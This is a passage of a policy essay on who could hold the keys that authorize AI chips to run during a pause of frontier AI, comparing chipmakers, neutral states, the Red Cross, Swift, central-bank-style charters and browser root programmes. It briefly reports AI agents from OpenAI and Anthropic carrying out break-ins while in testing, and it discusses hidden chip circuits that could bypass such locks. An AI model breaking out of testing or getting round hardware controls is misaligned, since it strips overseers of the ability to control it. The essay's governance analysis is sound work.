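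In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia presented Caliptra, an open-source design for the part of a data-centre chip that checks firmware at start-up and reports what is running. Anyone can inspect the design for flaws. It can hold several of the maker's public keys, and fuses can permanently retire one if a thief copies the matching private key.

Caliptra can require two signatures on its firmware, one from the maker and one from the chip's owner. Requiring an outside body's signature as well would be a fairly small technical step. But Caliptra is a design, so it can't hold the authorization keys itself. Each maker decides whether to use it and what to build around it, and the published files don't prove that the manufactured chips match them.

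### Testing bodies that the industry pays for

The Frontier Model Forum, founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, lets AI companies share safety research and information about threats. By July 2026 xAI was the only major frontier developer outside it, according to TechCentral. Its members know more about dangerous models than almost anyone, but they also fund and run the forum, and a pause would stop their own products. The forum should therefore supply evidence to key holders but have no vote.

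That month Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed something stronger, a testing body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that supervises American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would pay for it, but independent experts would hold most of the board seats. It would test frontier models for cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but would later have to pass the tests to sell in the US.

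The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, objected that voluntary compliance produces only suggestions. The plan doesn't explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models, and the US government could still act outside the process, as it did in June.

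FINRA's record is mixed. It is privately funded but can still fine firms and bar people from the industry. However, a review it commissioned in 2009 found that its staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar fraud, years before regulators stopped it. In 2024, a US appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the government had a chance to review the decision. If courts applied that reasoning to chips, a private American key holder might need government approval before cutting off a company.

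Hassabis's body would be most useful as an adviser to the signers. Even then, tests in the last 30 days before release would come late, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents carried out their 2026 break-ins while still in testing.

| Test | Nvidia | Trusted Computing Group | Frontier Model Forum | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | 2 | 2 | Washington could cripple Nvidia with export controls. No state runs the other two, but their member companies do |
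| Competence: keeping a key | 2 | 1 | 0 | Nvidia signs firmware for millions of chips but has lost other signing keys. The Group only writes standards |
| Competence: judging AI | 1 | 0 | 1 | Nvidia builds AI models, and the Forum can draw on its members' experts |
| Balance | 0 | 2 | 1 | Nvidia is subject to one host state. Chinese firms belong to the Group, but American ones have the most influence. American companies supply the Forum's members |
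| Past conduct | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nvidia resisted compulsory tracking, then adopted some of it. Nobody has seriously pressed the others |

### Can anyone check the chip?

In November 2026 Buterin argued that people can't trust a chip unless they can inspect its physical design. This condition is demanding for his own proposal, because a chip could pass every test of its lock and still contain a hidden circuit that lets one country's data centres keep running during a pause, or lets the chip's maker disable a rival's chips at any time.

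Inspectors can look for such circuits by removing a chip's layers one at a time, photographing them with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design files. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four chips and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes. But the most advanced of the four used a 28-nanometre process, several generations older and much coarser than the H100's. The method also destroys the chip, so inspectors can only check a sample.

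Infrared light passes through silicon, so inspectors can use it to examine a chip without destroying it. The hardware engineer Andrew Huang has demonstrated this with fairly cheap equipment. The images show the larger blocks of a chip but not the individual transistors in a modern one. Some sabotage is even harder to see. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that a factory could weaken a random number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of some transistors, leaving the wiring and visible layout unchanged.

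Inspectors also need the true design to compare with the images, and chipmakers guard their designs closely. Nvidia could publish the lock's design and keep the rest secret, but then nobody outside the company could rule out a bypass elsewhere on the chip.

A maker could instead put the lock in a separate security chip, built with older technology that inspectors can photograph more reliably. Buterin's scheme assumes a separate trusted chip. Such a chip would be easier to verify than Petrie's thousands of blocks spread across the processor, but an owner could also cut it out of the circuit much more easily. The enclosure around the two chips would then have to be tamper-proof, and Aarne and Petrie consider the enclosure the hardest part to verify.

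## Neutral states and neutral organizations

Most of the candidates, including chipmakers, have to obey their home governments. One way around this might be to give a key to a state or organization outside the rivalry, such as Switzerland or the Red Cross. Whether that would help depends on what "neutral" means, because people use the word in different ways.

Neutrality can be a legal status. Under treaties from 1907, a neutral state stays out of wars between other states and doesn't let either side use its territory for fighting. Both sides must respect its borders, which gives it legal protection against invasion but not against tariffs, sanctions or spying.

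An organization can also adopt neutrality as a working principle, promising to treat all sides alike. The promise keeps its staff from favouring one side, but a court or parliament can still give them orders.

Finally, neutrality can be a matter of reputation. A government that openly bullies a widely trusted party suffers politically. It avoids this if the pressure stays secret, and the party's good reputation may even help keep it secret.

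### Switzerland and other possible hosts

Switzerland is an obvious candidate because it belongs to no military alliance, has no frontier AI company to protect, and already hosts the ITU, ISO and IEC. American and Chinese negotiators held tariff talks in Geneva in May 2025, and Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980.

A neutral state's legal status would also suit a blanket signature. Under one of the 1907 Hague Conventions, a neutral state that restricts arms exports or the use of its telegraph lines in wartime must apply the restrictions equally to both sides. A blanket signature automatically treats both sides alike, but refusing a device-specific licence to one side's data centre would break the rule.

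The difficulty is that the Swiss government decides what neutrality requires. It adopted the EU's sanctions four days after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A popular initiative would have banned sanctions on countries at war, except those of the UN. Voters rejected it on 27 September 2026 by 70.15% to 29.85%, and it lost in all 26 cantons, according to News' *Swiss voters overwhelmingly reject initiative to enshrine stricter neutrality rules* (2026). The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said Switzerland would keep deciding on sanctions case by case, as Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reports.

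Switzerland's decision to join sanctions against Russia is defensible, since Russia had broken international law, and the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative* argues that joining in sanctions supports the international order. But the decision led Russia to stop treating Switzerland as neutral. In August 2022 Russia refused, on the grounds that Switzerland was no longer neutral, to let Swiss diplomats represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin* reports that Russia now sees Switzerland as a party to the conflict. A key holder in Geneva could therefore lose a major power's trust within a week because of a Swiss decision unrelated to AI.

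Austria and Singapore have weaker claims. A 1955 constitutional law forbids Austria to join military alliances or accept foreign bases, and Vienna hosts the IAEA. But Austria joined the EU in 1995 and must apply EU sanctions. Singapore isn't neutral in law, although it tries hard not to choose between Washington and Beijing. American warships use its naval base, and it imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022.

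A country can also give up its non-alignment altogether. Sweden had stayed out of military alliances for about two centuries, and Finland had done so since the Second World War. Finland applied to join NATO 83 days after the invasion of Ukraine and became a member in April 2023. Sweden followed in March 2024. If manufacturers had built Finnish and Swedish public keys into chips in 2021 to balance the American alliance, those chips would now depend on two of its members. The Norwegian-Finnish appeal for control of frontier AI likewise comes from two NATO countries.

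### Crypto AG

The strongest evidence against relying on reputation comes from Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines. Its Swedish owner, Boris Hagelin, cooperated with American intelligence from the 1950s. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly took over the firm.

The two agencies had the company build weaknesses into its machines so they could read customers' messages. Nehring (2020) reports in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* that more than 120 countries bought the equipment, including Iran and Saudi Arabia. A law firm in Liechtenstein helped hide who owned the company, and even the company's employees didn't know. In 1975 the company sold over 51 million Swiss francs' worth of equipment, and the agencies shared the profits. They also passed Argentina's messages to Britain during the Falklands War.

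Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for almost a year, though he knew nothing about the operation. The BND sold its half to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA dissolved the company in 2018, 48 years after the secret ownership began.

The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the GPDel, investigated after journalists broke the story in 2020. According to its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), Switzerland's foreign intelligence service learned in autumn 1993 who owned the company. The service kept this secret and collected technical details so it could read the messages too, later with American consent. When Swiss police investigated the company, the service told them it had no sign of foreign agencies behind it. No defence minister learned of the ownership until 2019.

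The committee concluded that the Swiss authorities share responsibility for what Crypto AG did. It also found that Swiss law allows the country's intelligence service to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign service to gather information abroad. It isn't clear that this permission extends to forging a chip authorization, but it is a reason to doubt that basing a key holder in Switzerland would protect it from intelligence services. The committee noted that a foreign agency may want a Swiss company as cover because of the country's neutral image.

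The government replied that it saw no breach of the 1907 treaty. The Swiss Federal Council's *Fall Crypto AG* (2021) adds that the affair hadn't hurt Switzerland's credibility, since hardly any other country had reacted. The lack of reaction may only mean that other governments already had low expectations of Switzerland. Swiss scholars disagree about the law. According to Swissinfo, the international law expert Oliver Diggelmann sees a clear violation of neutrality, while the political scientist Laurent Goetschel thinks the question matters only if the authorities knew. The intelligence service did know, but it hid this from the ministers above it.

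Two kinds of government avoided Crypto AG's weak machines. The Soviet Union and China never bought the company's machines, Nehring reports, and GPDel found that the company never supplied weak ones to the Swiss authorities, who were able to inspect the designs. However, another Swiss maker sold the Swiss authorities insecure equipment. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) identifies that maker as Omnisec, citing the Swiss broadcaster SRF.

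The right to inspect a key holder matters far more than where it is located. American and Chinese engineers should be able to open the hardware security modules, watch the staff create the key, and come back unannounced. Without such checks, a foreign agency could hold a copy of a neutral country's key for decades. A public log would expose a forged signature, but only after somebody had used it to restart the chips.

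### Four neutral nations in Korea

If rivals can't agree on one party they both trust, each could choose some of the neutrals. The two sides in the Korean War tried this. Their armistice of 27 July 1953 barred both from building up their forces in Korea, and a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check that they obeyed.

The Korean armistice set up a commission of four neutral countries, and it counted a country as neutral if its troops hadn't fought in Korea. The US-led United Nations Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet allies. The neutral commission had no fifth member to break a tie and no power to enforce anything. Jonsson explains that it reported to a joint military commission, which passed the reports on to the opposing commanders.

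According to Time, the inspection teams moved freely around South Korea, but in the North their Communist members obstructed them wherever there were violations to find. Time was hardly impartial, but the commission's Swedish member also reported in 1954 that nobody had carried out any checks in the North "for many months", according to *Arms Inspection In Korea*, a 1956 New Zealand newspaper article on Papers Past. In 1955 the Swedes recommended abolishing the commission because it served no useful purpose.

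On 31 May 1956 the UN Command decided to suspend the inspections, calling this a "remedial step", according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Communist side offered to accept a temporary withdrawal if it could still send periodic teams to the South. The Command rejected the offer on 4 June, as Papers Past's *Expulsion in Korea* reports.

Obstruction was only one reason the inspections ended. The US State Department's *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission* covers the removal of the inspectors and the introduction of advanced weapons into Korea in the same chapter. The United States stationed nuclear weapons in the South in 1958. By then both sides had found the inspections inconvenient, and the neutrals couldn't make either of them cooperate. The commission still exists but has had no inspections to carry out since 1956, according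 to Dodis, which publishes Switzerland's diplomatic documents.

If each side chose two of four chip signers, requiring three signatures would let either pair stop the chips on its own, and requiring only two would let either pair keep them running. A fifth signer acceptable to both sides would solve this under a 3-of-5 rule, but it would decide every dispute between them, and both governments would put all their pressure on it.

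Two signers from each side and three that both accept, under a 4-of-7 rule, would be safer. Either side would then need to win over two of the three joint signers to run or stop the chips. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague has worked on a similar principle since 1981. Each country appoints three judges, those six choose three more from other countries, and an outside authority chooses if they can't agree. The tribunal has dealt with nearly 4,000 claims. But the neutral judges' position can be difficult, as in 1984, when two Iranian judges physically attacked a Swedish colleague.

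### The Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) visits prisoners and helps civilians in war. On paper it fits Buterin's non-military seat very well. It is a private association in Geneva. Its governing assembly consists of Swiss citizens and chooses its own members, so no foreign government can dismiss its president. A 1993 agreement with Switzerland protects its premises and archives from the Swiss authorities and gives it immunity from Swiss courts. International criminal courts accept that they can't make its staff testify.

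Governments allow the ICRC into their prisons partly because it normally reports its findings to them in private. A chip key holder should instead publish its reasons whenever it withholds a signature.

The ICRC's record under pressure is mixed. In October 1942 its members considered a public appeal about the treatment of civilians in the war. Philipp Etter, a member who was also president of Switzerland, argued against it, and they dropped the idea. The ICRC has since called its response to the Holocaust the greatest failure in its history. It has been firmer with the United States, usually its largest donor. In 2007 it told the US government in a confidential report that the CIA's treatment of prisoners amounted to torture.

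The ICRC's 2021–22 breach exposed data on more than 515,000 people, including prisoners and people separated from their families by war, according to its *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). The intruders were in its systems for 70 days before they were detected, long enough for ten weekly authorization signatures. To its credit, the ICRC told the public the same week it detected the attack, whereas the UN had kept quiet about its own breach.

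The bigger problem is that the ICRC's principles forbid it to take sides in hostilities or engage in political controversies, and few decisions would be more controversial than stopping the world's AI chips. During a war, a blanket pause could hurt the army that relied more on AI, and that army's government might respond by closing its prisons to the ICRC, which would harm the prisoners. The government might do this even if another body had ordered the pause. The ICRC should turn the job down, and probably would.

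### Swift

Swift, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries the messages banks use to move money between countries. By 2014 it had more than 10,500 customers in over 200 countries and territories. It issues digital certificates to its users and runs around the clock, which makes it one of the few candidates with relevant experience of device-specific licensing. But Petrie's design involves two billion licences a day, about forty times the number of messages Swift carries daily.

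Swift describes itself as neutral, but it has never claimed to be exempt from the law. In 2012 the EU prohibited companies like Swift from serving Iranian banks it had sanctioned. Swift (2012) announced that it would disconnect them, and its chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". When people called on it two years later to disconnect Israel and Russia, Swift (2014) replied that it would not make such decisions on its own in response to political pressure. ICANN gave Ukraine a similar answer in 2022.

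The law changed again with an EU regulation of 1 March 2022, which ordered Swift to disconnect seven Russian entities. Swift (2022) reports that it did so on 12 March. Swift couldn't reconnect Russian banks unless the EU first changed its sanctions, according to an expert quoted in Report.az's *EU does not intend to allow Russia to join SWIFT*.

Swift's conduct described so far fits a policy of obeying only EU law, but its suspension of several Iranian banks in November 2018 does not. The United States had left the nuclear deal and warned that Swift could face American sanctions if it kept serving the banks. EU law didn't require the suspension, and the EU had even forbidden European companies to comply with the American measures. Swift, which says it cannot choose which jurisdiction's sanctions to follow, said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Losing access to American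 banks would certainly have damaged that system. Still, the United States got its way over the objections of Swift's host authorities.

The location of Swift's equipment mattered too. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed transfer records from Swift's American data centre. Newspapers revealed this in 2006, and Swift then built a centre in Switzerland so that it could keep messages sent within Europe out of the United States. It is sensible to use a neutral country to host equipment in this way, but not to treat its neutrality as a guarantee of good behaviour.

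### Neutral ground and the host's law

| Test | Swiss public agency | ICRC | Swift | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0 | 2 | 1 | The Swiss government could replace its agency's head. No state can dismiss the ICRC's, though it relies on a few large donors. American sanctions could cripple Swift |
| Competence: keeping a key | 2 | 1 | 3 | Switzerland signs passports. The ICRC has no record of signing. Swift has run a certificate service for years |
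| Competence: judging AI | 1 | 0 | 0 | Swiss universities build AI models, but the other two have no such expertise |
| Balance | 0 | 1 | 2 | One state controls the agency. The ICRC's assembly is Swiss. Swift's owners are worldwide, but Western banks have the most influence |
| Past conduct | 1 | 1 | 1 | All three have resisted powerful states at some times and given way at others |

Neutrality adds little protection if the key holder is an ordinary company or foundation, because the host state can bind it through sanctions, court orders and police searches, even if its statutes promise to treat everyone alike. A treaty body with immunities is much better protected. Being based in a neutral state helps such a body, because the host has less reason of its own to interfere.

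That advantage disappears if the founders put several signers in Geneva. If three signers there were withholding their signatures, even a 5% chance that a government could pressure Switzerland into making them all sign would be fifty times the 0.1% calculated earlier for three independent signers. No country, however neutral, should host more than one signer.

The agreement with the host must also guard against the failures in these cases. It should exempt the key holder from the host's sanctions, bar the host's intelligence service from working with or through it, and give rival states' engineers a permanent right to inspect it. The host should have to give at least a year's notice before ending the arrangement. Finland went from non-alignment to NATO membership in just over 13 months, so the holder's site abroad should always be ready to take over.

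## Protecting a holder from pressure: the central bank model

An agreement with the host country protects a key holder from that country, but not from the governments that appoint its board and fund it. Central banks have long dealt with this problem. A government facing an election usually wants lower interest rates, because the extra jobs and spending come quickly and the inflation comes later. Many countries have therefore given control of interest rates to officials whom ministers can't easily replace. A government whose data centres were off would face a similar temptation, since restarting them would restore the income at once and any disaster would come later.

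### The rules that protect a central bank

The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve 14-year terms. One term ends every two years, so a president can normally fill only two seats in four years, though early resignations often open more. The six members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and can't be reappointed, so they have less reason to please the governments that chose them.

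A US president can remove a Fed governor only "for cause". A euro-area country can dismiss its central bank governor only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the job, and the governor can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice. Latvia barred its governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from office in February 2018 over bribery allegations. The Court annulled the ban a year later because Latvia hadn't supplied enough evidence. A Latvian court convicted him in 2023, so strong protection may also keep a guilty official in office.

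Separate rules protect a central bank's funding and its freedom from instructions. The Fed pays its costs mainly from interest on the bonds it holds, and Congress does not control its budget, according to the official summary of the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). Under Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, neither the European Central Bank (ECB) nor its decision-makers "shall seek or take instructions" from EU institutions, governments or anyone else. The same article commits governments not to try to influence them.

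The ECB also has a narrow written goal of stable prices, which it defines as 2% inflation. Both banks publish accounts of their policy meetings within about a month, and their heads regularly answer legislators' questions.

### Scoring the rules

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) presents the best-known index of central bank independence. It scores the central bank laws of 72 countries on 16 features, each from 0 to 1. A governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, a five-year term 0.5, and a term of less than four years 0. A law that lets the government dismiss the governor at will scores 0, while one that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83. A law with no provision for dismissal scores 1, which may be too generous, because a president might claim that power anyway.

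In the weighted total, limits on lending to the government count for 50%, the rules about the governor for 20%, and policy-making and the bank's goals for 15% each. A key holder does not lend money, so half of that total does not apply to it.

### Does independence lower inflation?

*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. It scored each country's central bank independence from 1 to 4 by averaging two earlier indices. Inflation averaged about 3% a year in Germany and Switzerland, which scored highest, and about 8% in New Zealand and Spain, which scored lowest. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relationship with independence, so low inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

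Cukierman and colleagues found a similar pattern for legal independence in industrial countries but not in developing ones. They also counted how often governors left office between 1950 and 1989. Iceland changed its governor about once in 33 years, and Argentina almost once a year. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governors changed more often. The difference between the two measures agrees with Lall's finding that an institution's formal autonomy is a poor guide to its actual autonomy. High inflation may also get governors dismissed, so it could be partly a cause of the turnover.

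The main objection is that something else could cause both independence and low inflation. Adam Posen argued in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) that low inflation needs the support of a powerful group, especially banks, and that the same group defends the central bank. He measured that group's strength using features such as the kinds of business banks could do and how fragmented the political parties were. When he controlled for this measure, independence had no significant effect of its own. Bernd Hayo made a related argument about the public in *Inflation Culture, Central Bank Independence and Price Stability* (1998). Using European opinion surveys, he found that people were more sensitive to rising prices in countries with low inflation.

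Later studies use more countries and better data, and their results are more favorable to independence. Garriga and Rodriguez (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, especially in democracies. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, found that reforms had the largest effect in countries with moderate limits on their rulers. Rulers could ignore the reforms if the limits were weak, and policy was already fairly good in countries with strong limits.

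Thomas Drechsel took a more direct approach in *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), collecting records of personal contacts between US presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. He used Richard Nixon's well-documented campaign for lower interest rates to identify pressure. He estimates that six months of pressure half as strong as Nixon's raised American prices by roughly 7–8% in the long run. This estimate depends heavily on how well Nixon's behaviour identifies pressure by other presidents.

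Independence therefore probably helps, but less than the early charts suggested, and mostly where someone can make a government obey the law. Posen's objection is serious for a key holder because savers and lenders want low inflation every year, while no comparably rich or organized group has a regular interest in being able to stop AI chips.

### Turkey

Turkey gave its central bank legal independence in 2001. In 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, decrees let President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appoint the governor alone. He dismissed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019 and said afterwards that Çetinkaya hadn't followed instructions on interest rates. Çetinkaya's successor served for 16 months.

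Naci Ağbal became governor of Turkey's central bank in November 2020 and raised its main interest rate from 10.25% to 19%. President Erdoğan dismissed him on 20 March 2021, two days after the last increase. Under Ağbal's successor, the bank began cutting the rate in September and reached 14% by December, although inflation was rising. Official annual inflation rose from 16% in March 2021 to 85.5% in October 2022.

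The dismissals don't explain all of that. Energy prices jumped worldwide after Russia invaded Ukraine, and euro-area inflation also peaked in October 2022. But the euro-area peak was 10.6%, and the ECB was raising rates while Turkey was cutting them.

Erdoğan's example is worrying for a key holder because he had to do so little. He could keep replacing governors until one agreed with him, without closing the bank or rewriting its goal.

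### The United States since 2025

American protections have held up better, though only narrowly. President Trump had been pressing the Fed to lower interest rates. On 25 August 2025, he told Lisa Cook, one of its governors, that he was removing her, citing allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before joining the Fed. Cook denies wrongdoing and says the real reason was her votes on interest rates, according to Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026). No president had tried to fire a governor before in the Fed's 111 years.

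A federal judge ordered on 9 September that Cook stay in office while she sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court left that order in place by 5 votes to 4. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out the main holdings:

- Courts can review a president's claim to have cause.
- A governor must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before removal.
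- A court can keep a governor in office while the case continues.

The Supreme Court required a "substantial threshold" for "cause", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The Court didn't fully define "cause" or decide whether Cook had done anything wrong.

The same day, the Court held that presidents can dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, as WTOP News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports. The Court justified the Fed's exception by pointing to national banks that go back to the eighteenth century. An American agency that licensed AI chips would have no such history, so a president could probably dismiss its head at will even if Congress copied all the Fed's protections into the agency's founding law. The ruling shouldn't affect a treaty body, which isn't part of the US government.

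Trump then tried again to fire Cook, this time through a hearing. A memorandum of 7 October set up a committee to decide whether there was cause, according to The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*. Its three members are Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary, and an official he appointed to lead another agency. Cook's lawyers at first welcomed a chance to present the facts, but on 17 November they said she would not attend, calling the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026).

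A right to a hearing gives an official little protection if the accuser chooses the panel. The committee planned to go ahead in December and reserved the right to count Lisa Cook's absence against her. Raw Story's *Trump sics 'committee of inquiry' on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that both sides had asked the trial judge to pause the lawsuit. By mid-November, no court had finally ruled on whether Trump had cause to remove her.

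Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair until May 2026, faced a criminal investigation. Prosecutors subpoenaed the Fed over his testimony about renovating its offices. In March a judge threw out the subpoenas, finding them a pretext to make him lower rates or resign, according to CBS News' *Justice Department drops probe into Fed Chair Jerome Powell*. Prosecutors closed the case in April. Politics may have helped Powell as much as the law did, because Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, had refused to confirm any new Fed nominee until prosecutors closed the case. *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell* (Brown, 2026) reports that in October the attorney general ruled out reopening it.

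Powell stayed on as an ordinary governor. Trump chose Kevin Warsh to succeed him as chair, yet the Fed raised rates under Warsh in September. So far the pressure hasn't produced the lower rates Trump wanted, though nobody outside the Fed can know whether it changed any votes.

### A model charter

The charter below is for a holder that decides for itself when to refuse a signature. If another body makes that decision, that body needs the same protections.

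| Clause | Central bank rule it copies |
|---|---|
| 1. The holder may refuse to sign only to prevent mass deaths or a loss of human control over AI. It must ignore trade, profits and military advantage. | The ECB's primary goal of stable prices |
| 2. Seven members of different nationalities each serve one eight-year term, and terms end at least a year apart. Every decision to sign or refuse takes four votes. | The ECB's single terms and the Fed's staggered ones |
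| 3. Only an independent tribunal may remove a member, and only for incapacity or serious misconduct. The member sees the evidence, has 30 days to answer and stays in office until the tribunal rules, within 90 days. A vote on signing is never misconduct. | The euro area's rules on dismissing governors, plus the notice and hearing that the US Supreme Court required for Cook |
| 4. Members and staff may not seek or take instructions, and member states may not give any. The holder publishes every attempt within a week. | Article 130 of the EU treaty; the duty to publish is new |
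| 5. No member state may prosecute members for official acts, and the holder pays for their legal defence. | The legal immunity of ECB officials |
| 6. The founders pay in an endowment before the first signature, and the holder sets its own budget. | The Fed's own income |
| 7. The holder publishes its votes and reasons within three days of any refusal. Its chair answers legislators' questions twice a year. | The Fed's published minutes and regular testimony to Congress |
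| 8. Once a pause has lasted 90 days, member states may end it by a two-thirds vote, in public and with written reasons. | The Canadian finance minister's power to overrule the Bank of Canada by a published order |
| 9. For five years after leaving, members may not work for a government or an AI company. | The Fed's two-year ban on jobs at its member banks for governors who leave early |
| 10. Every member state must agree to any change in this charter, and no change affects a pause already under way. | The EU treaties' requirement of unanimity |

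Under clause 2, even a government that controlled every new appointment would need at least three years to place four members, which is longer than the two-year pause Buterin has in mind.

Clause 3 would have kept the OPCW's head in office in 2002 until a tribunal had heard him. It also covers the fifteen days between Trump's letter and the judge's order in Cook's case, which would have included two Sunday deadlines for a weekly signer. The founders should also check candidates' finances before appointing them and bar later charges based on anything they knew then. Otherwise, someone who wanted the chips restarted could use an old mortgage form as grounds for removing the signer.

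Clause 6 is hard to copy exactly, because a central bank earns its income by creating money and lending it. An endowment earning 3% a year after inflation would have to be $200–270 million to cover the $6–8 million a year estimated earlier for running a signer. Testing frontier models as well would cost far more, and a budget the size of the British institute's £66 million would need an endowment of about £2.2 billion.

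Clause 10 is very hard to change, so technical details such as chip thresholds belong in a separate document that is easier to amend. Taking the key away from the whole institution also needs its own procedure.

### Where the copy fails

Inflation figures come out every month. The public will usually see a central bank's mistake in prices within a year or two, and the bank can cite the same figures when it does well. A key holder whose pause prevented a catastrophe would have no comparable figure to cite. Many people would see only the closed data centres and conclude that the holder had panicked.

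Financial markets also protect central banks. The Turkish lira fell by as much as 15% on the first trading day after Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal, so the decision hurt him immediately. By contrast, AI companies' shares would probably rise if a government forced out members who were withholding a signature.

Central bankers also get regular practice at resisting pressure. The Fed has eight scheduled meetings a year on interest rates, and its members regularly make decisions that somebody powerful dislikes. A key holder might sign every week for 20 years before it first had to refuse under enormous pressure, and nobody, including its own members, would know beforehand whether they could do it.

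The most serious gap is enforcement. Cook kept her job because an American judge ordered it and the American government obeyed. The ECB can rely on the EU's Court of Justice, whose rulings member states mostly follow. No court has comparable authority over both the American and Chinese governments, so a government that broke clause 4 might face only embarrassment. The founders could require every member state to write the charter into its own law, which would let a domestic judge stop some kinds of interference. Acemoglu and colleagues' results suggest that this would work much better in countries where the government already obeys its courts.

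### Power without elections

Critics of central banks complain that unelected officials make decisions that put people out of work, and that voters can't remove them. The complaint is stronger against a key holder, since a blanket pause could close whole businesses in a week. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets conditions for giving power to unelected bodies. They include a goal that outsiders can monitor, broad agreement in society on that goal, and leaving elected politicians to make the big choices about who gains and who loses. A key holder can't easily meet the first condition, and a long pause would break the last.

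The usual reply is that politicians choose the central bank's goal and the bank is free only in how it pursues it, a distinction Debelle and Fischer drew in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* (1994). The charter does the same. Governments write clause 1 and can overrule the holder under clause 8, but only openly, in a vote that records their names. Canada's finance minister has had a similar power since the 1960s and has never used it, perhaps because using it would be so public.

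This reply is convincing for the first weeks of a pause, when legislatures would have no time to study the evidence, but much less convincing after a year. If the scheme had 30 member states, ending a pause would take 20 votes, so 11 governments could keep the chips off against the wishes of the other 19. The founders could instead let a simple majority end a pause, but the charter would then guarantee little more than a 90-day delay.

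## Removing a holder: the certificate authority precedent

The model charter protects the people inside a key-holding body, but it doesn't help if the body has had its key stolen, keeps missing deadlines or has come under a government's control. The other signers then need a way to continue without it. Browser makers have faced a similar problem since at least 2011, when they had to stop trusting a company that signed certificates for websites.

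A *certificate authority*, usually a private company, signs a website's X.509 certificate after checking that the applicant controls the web address. A browser follows the signatures from that certificate, through one or more intermediate certificates, to a root certificate, which contains one of the authority's main public keys. The browser accepts the site only if that root is in its *root store*, a built-in list of trusted roots.

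Mozilla, Google, Apple and Microsoft each decide which authorities are on the list through a *root programme*. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), a root stays only if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of keeping it, and Google reserves the right to act "at its sole discretion".

ITLDC's *When a Certificate Authority Loses Public Trust* explains that a trusted certificate authority can issue a certificate for almost any website unless it is technically restricted. The web therefore works like a 1-of-n rule, in which one bad signer can do great harm. An authority that stops signing does less harm, because its customers can go to another one.

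### From a complaint to a software update

A removal usually goes through four steps:

1. **Evidence.** Anyone who notices a wrongly issued certificate can report it on Mozilla's public bug tracker. An authority can also lose its place by ignoring Mozilla's messages or failing to supply its annual audit, according to Mozilla's *CA/Maintenance and Enforcement*.
2. **Public discussion.** The authority explains what went wrong and what it will change, and outside experts question it.
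3. **Deadline.** Each root programme decides for itself. It often sets a date after which it will reject new certificates, while older ones work until they expire.
4. **Software update.** The browser maker sends out the new list. In an emergency, it can block a certificate within hours through a list that browsers download in the background.

Entrust, a large and long-established certificate authority, went through this process in 2024. Writing for Google, Dickson (2024) accused it of breaking industry rules, sometimes knowingly, reporting incidents late and not keeping its promises (*Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store*). Entrust wrote two reports on how it would improve, but neither convinced Google. On 27 June Google announced the removal. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued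 after 11 November, which gave websites 137 days to find another supplier.

A company could still set Chrome to trust Entrust on its own computers. Chips could not allow that kind of exception, because the lock is meant to restrain their owner, who will prefer whichever list of trusted authorities keeps the chips running. Browser users normally want the latest list because it protects them.

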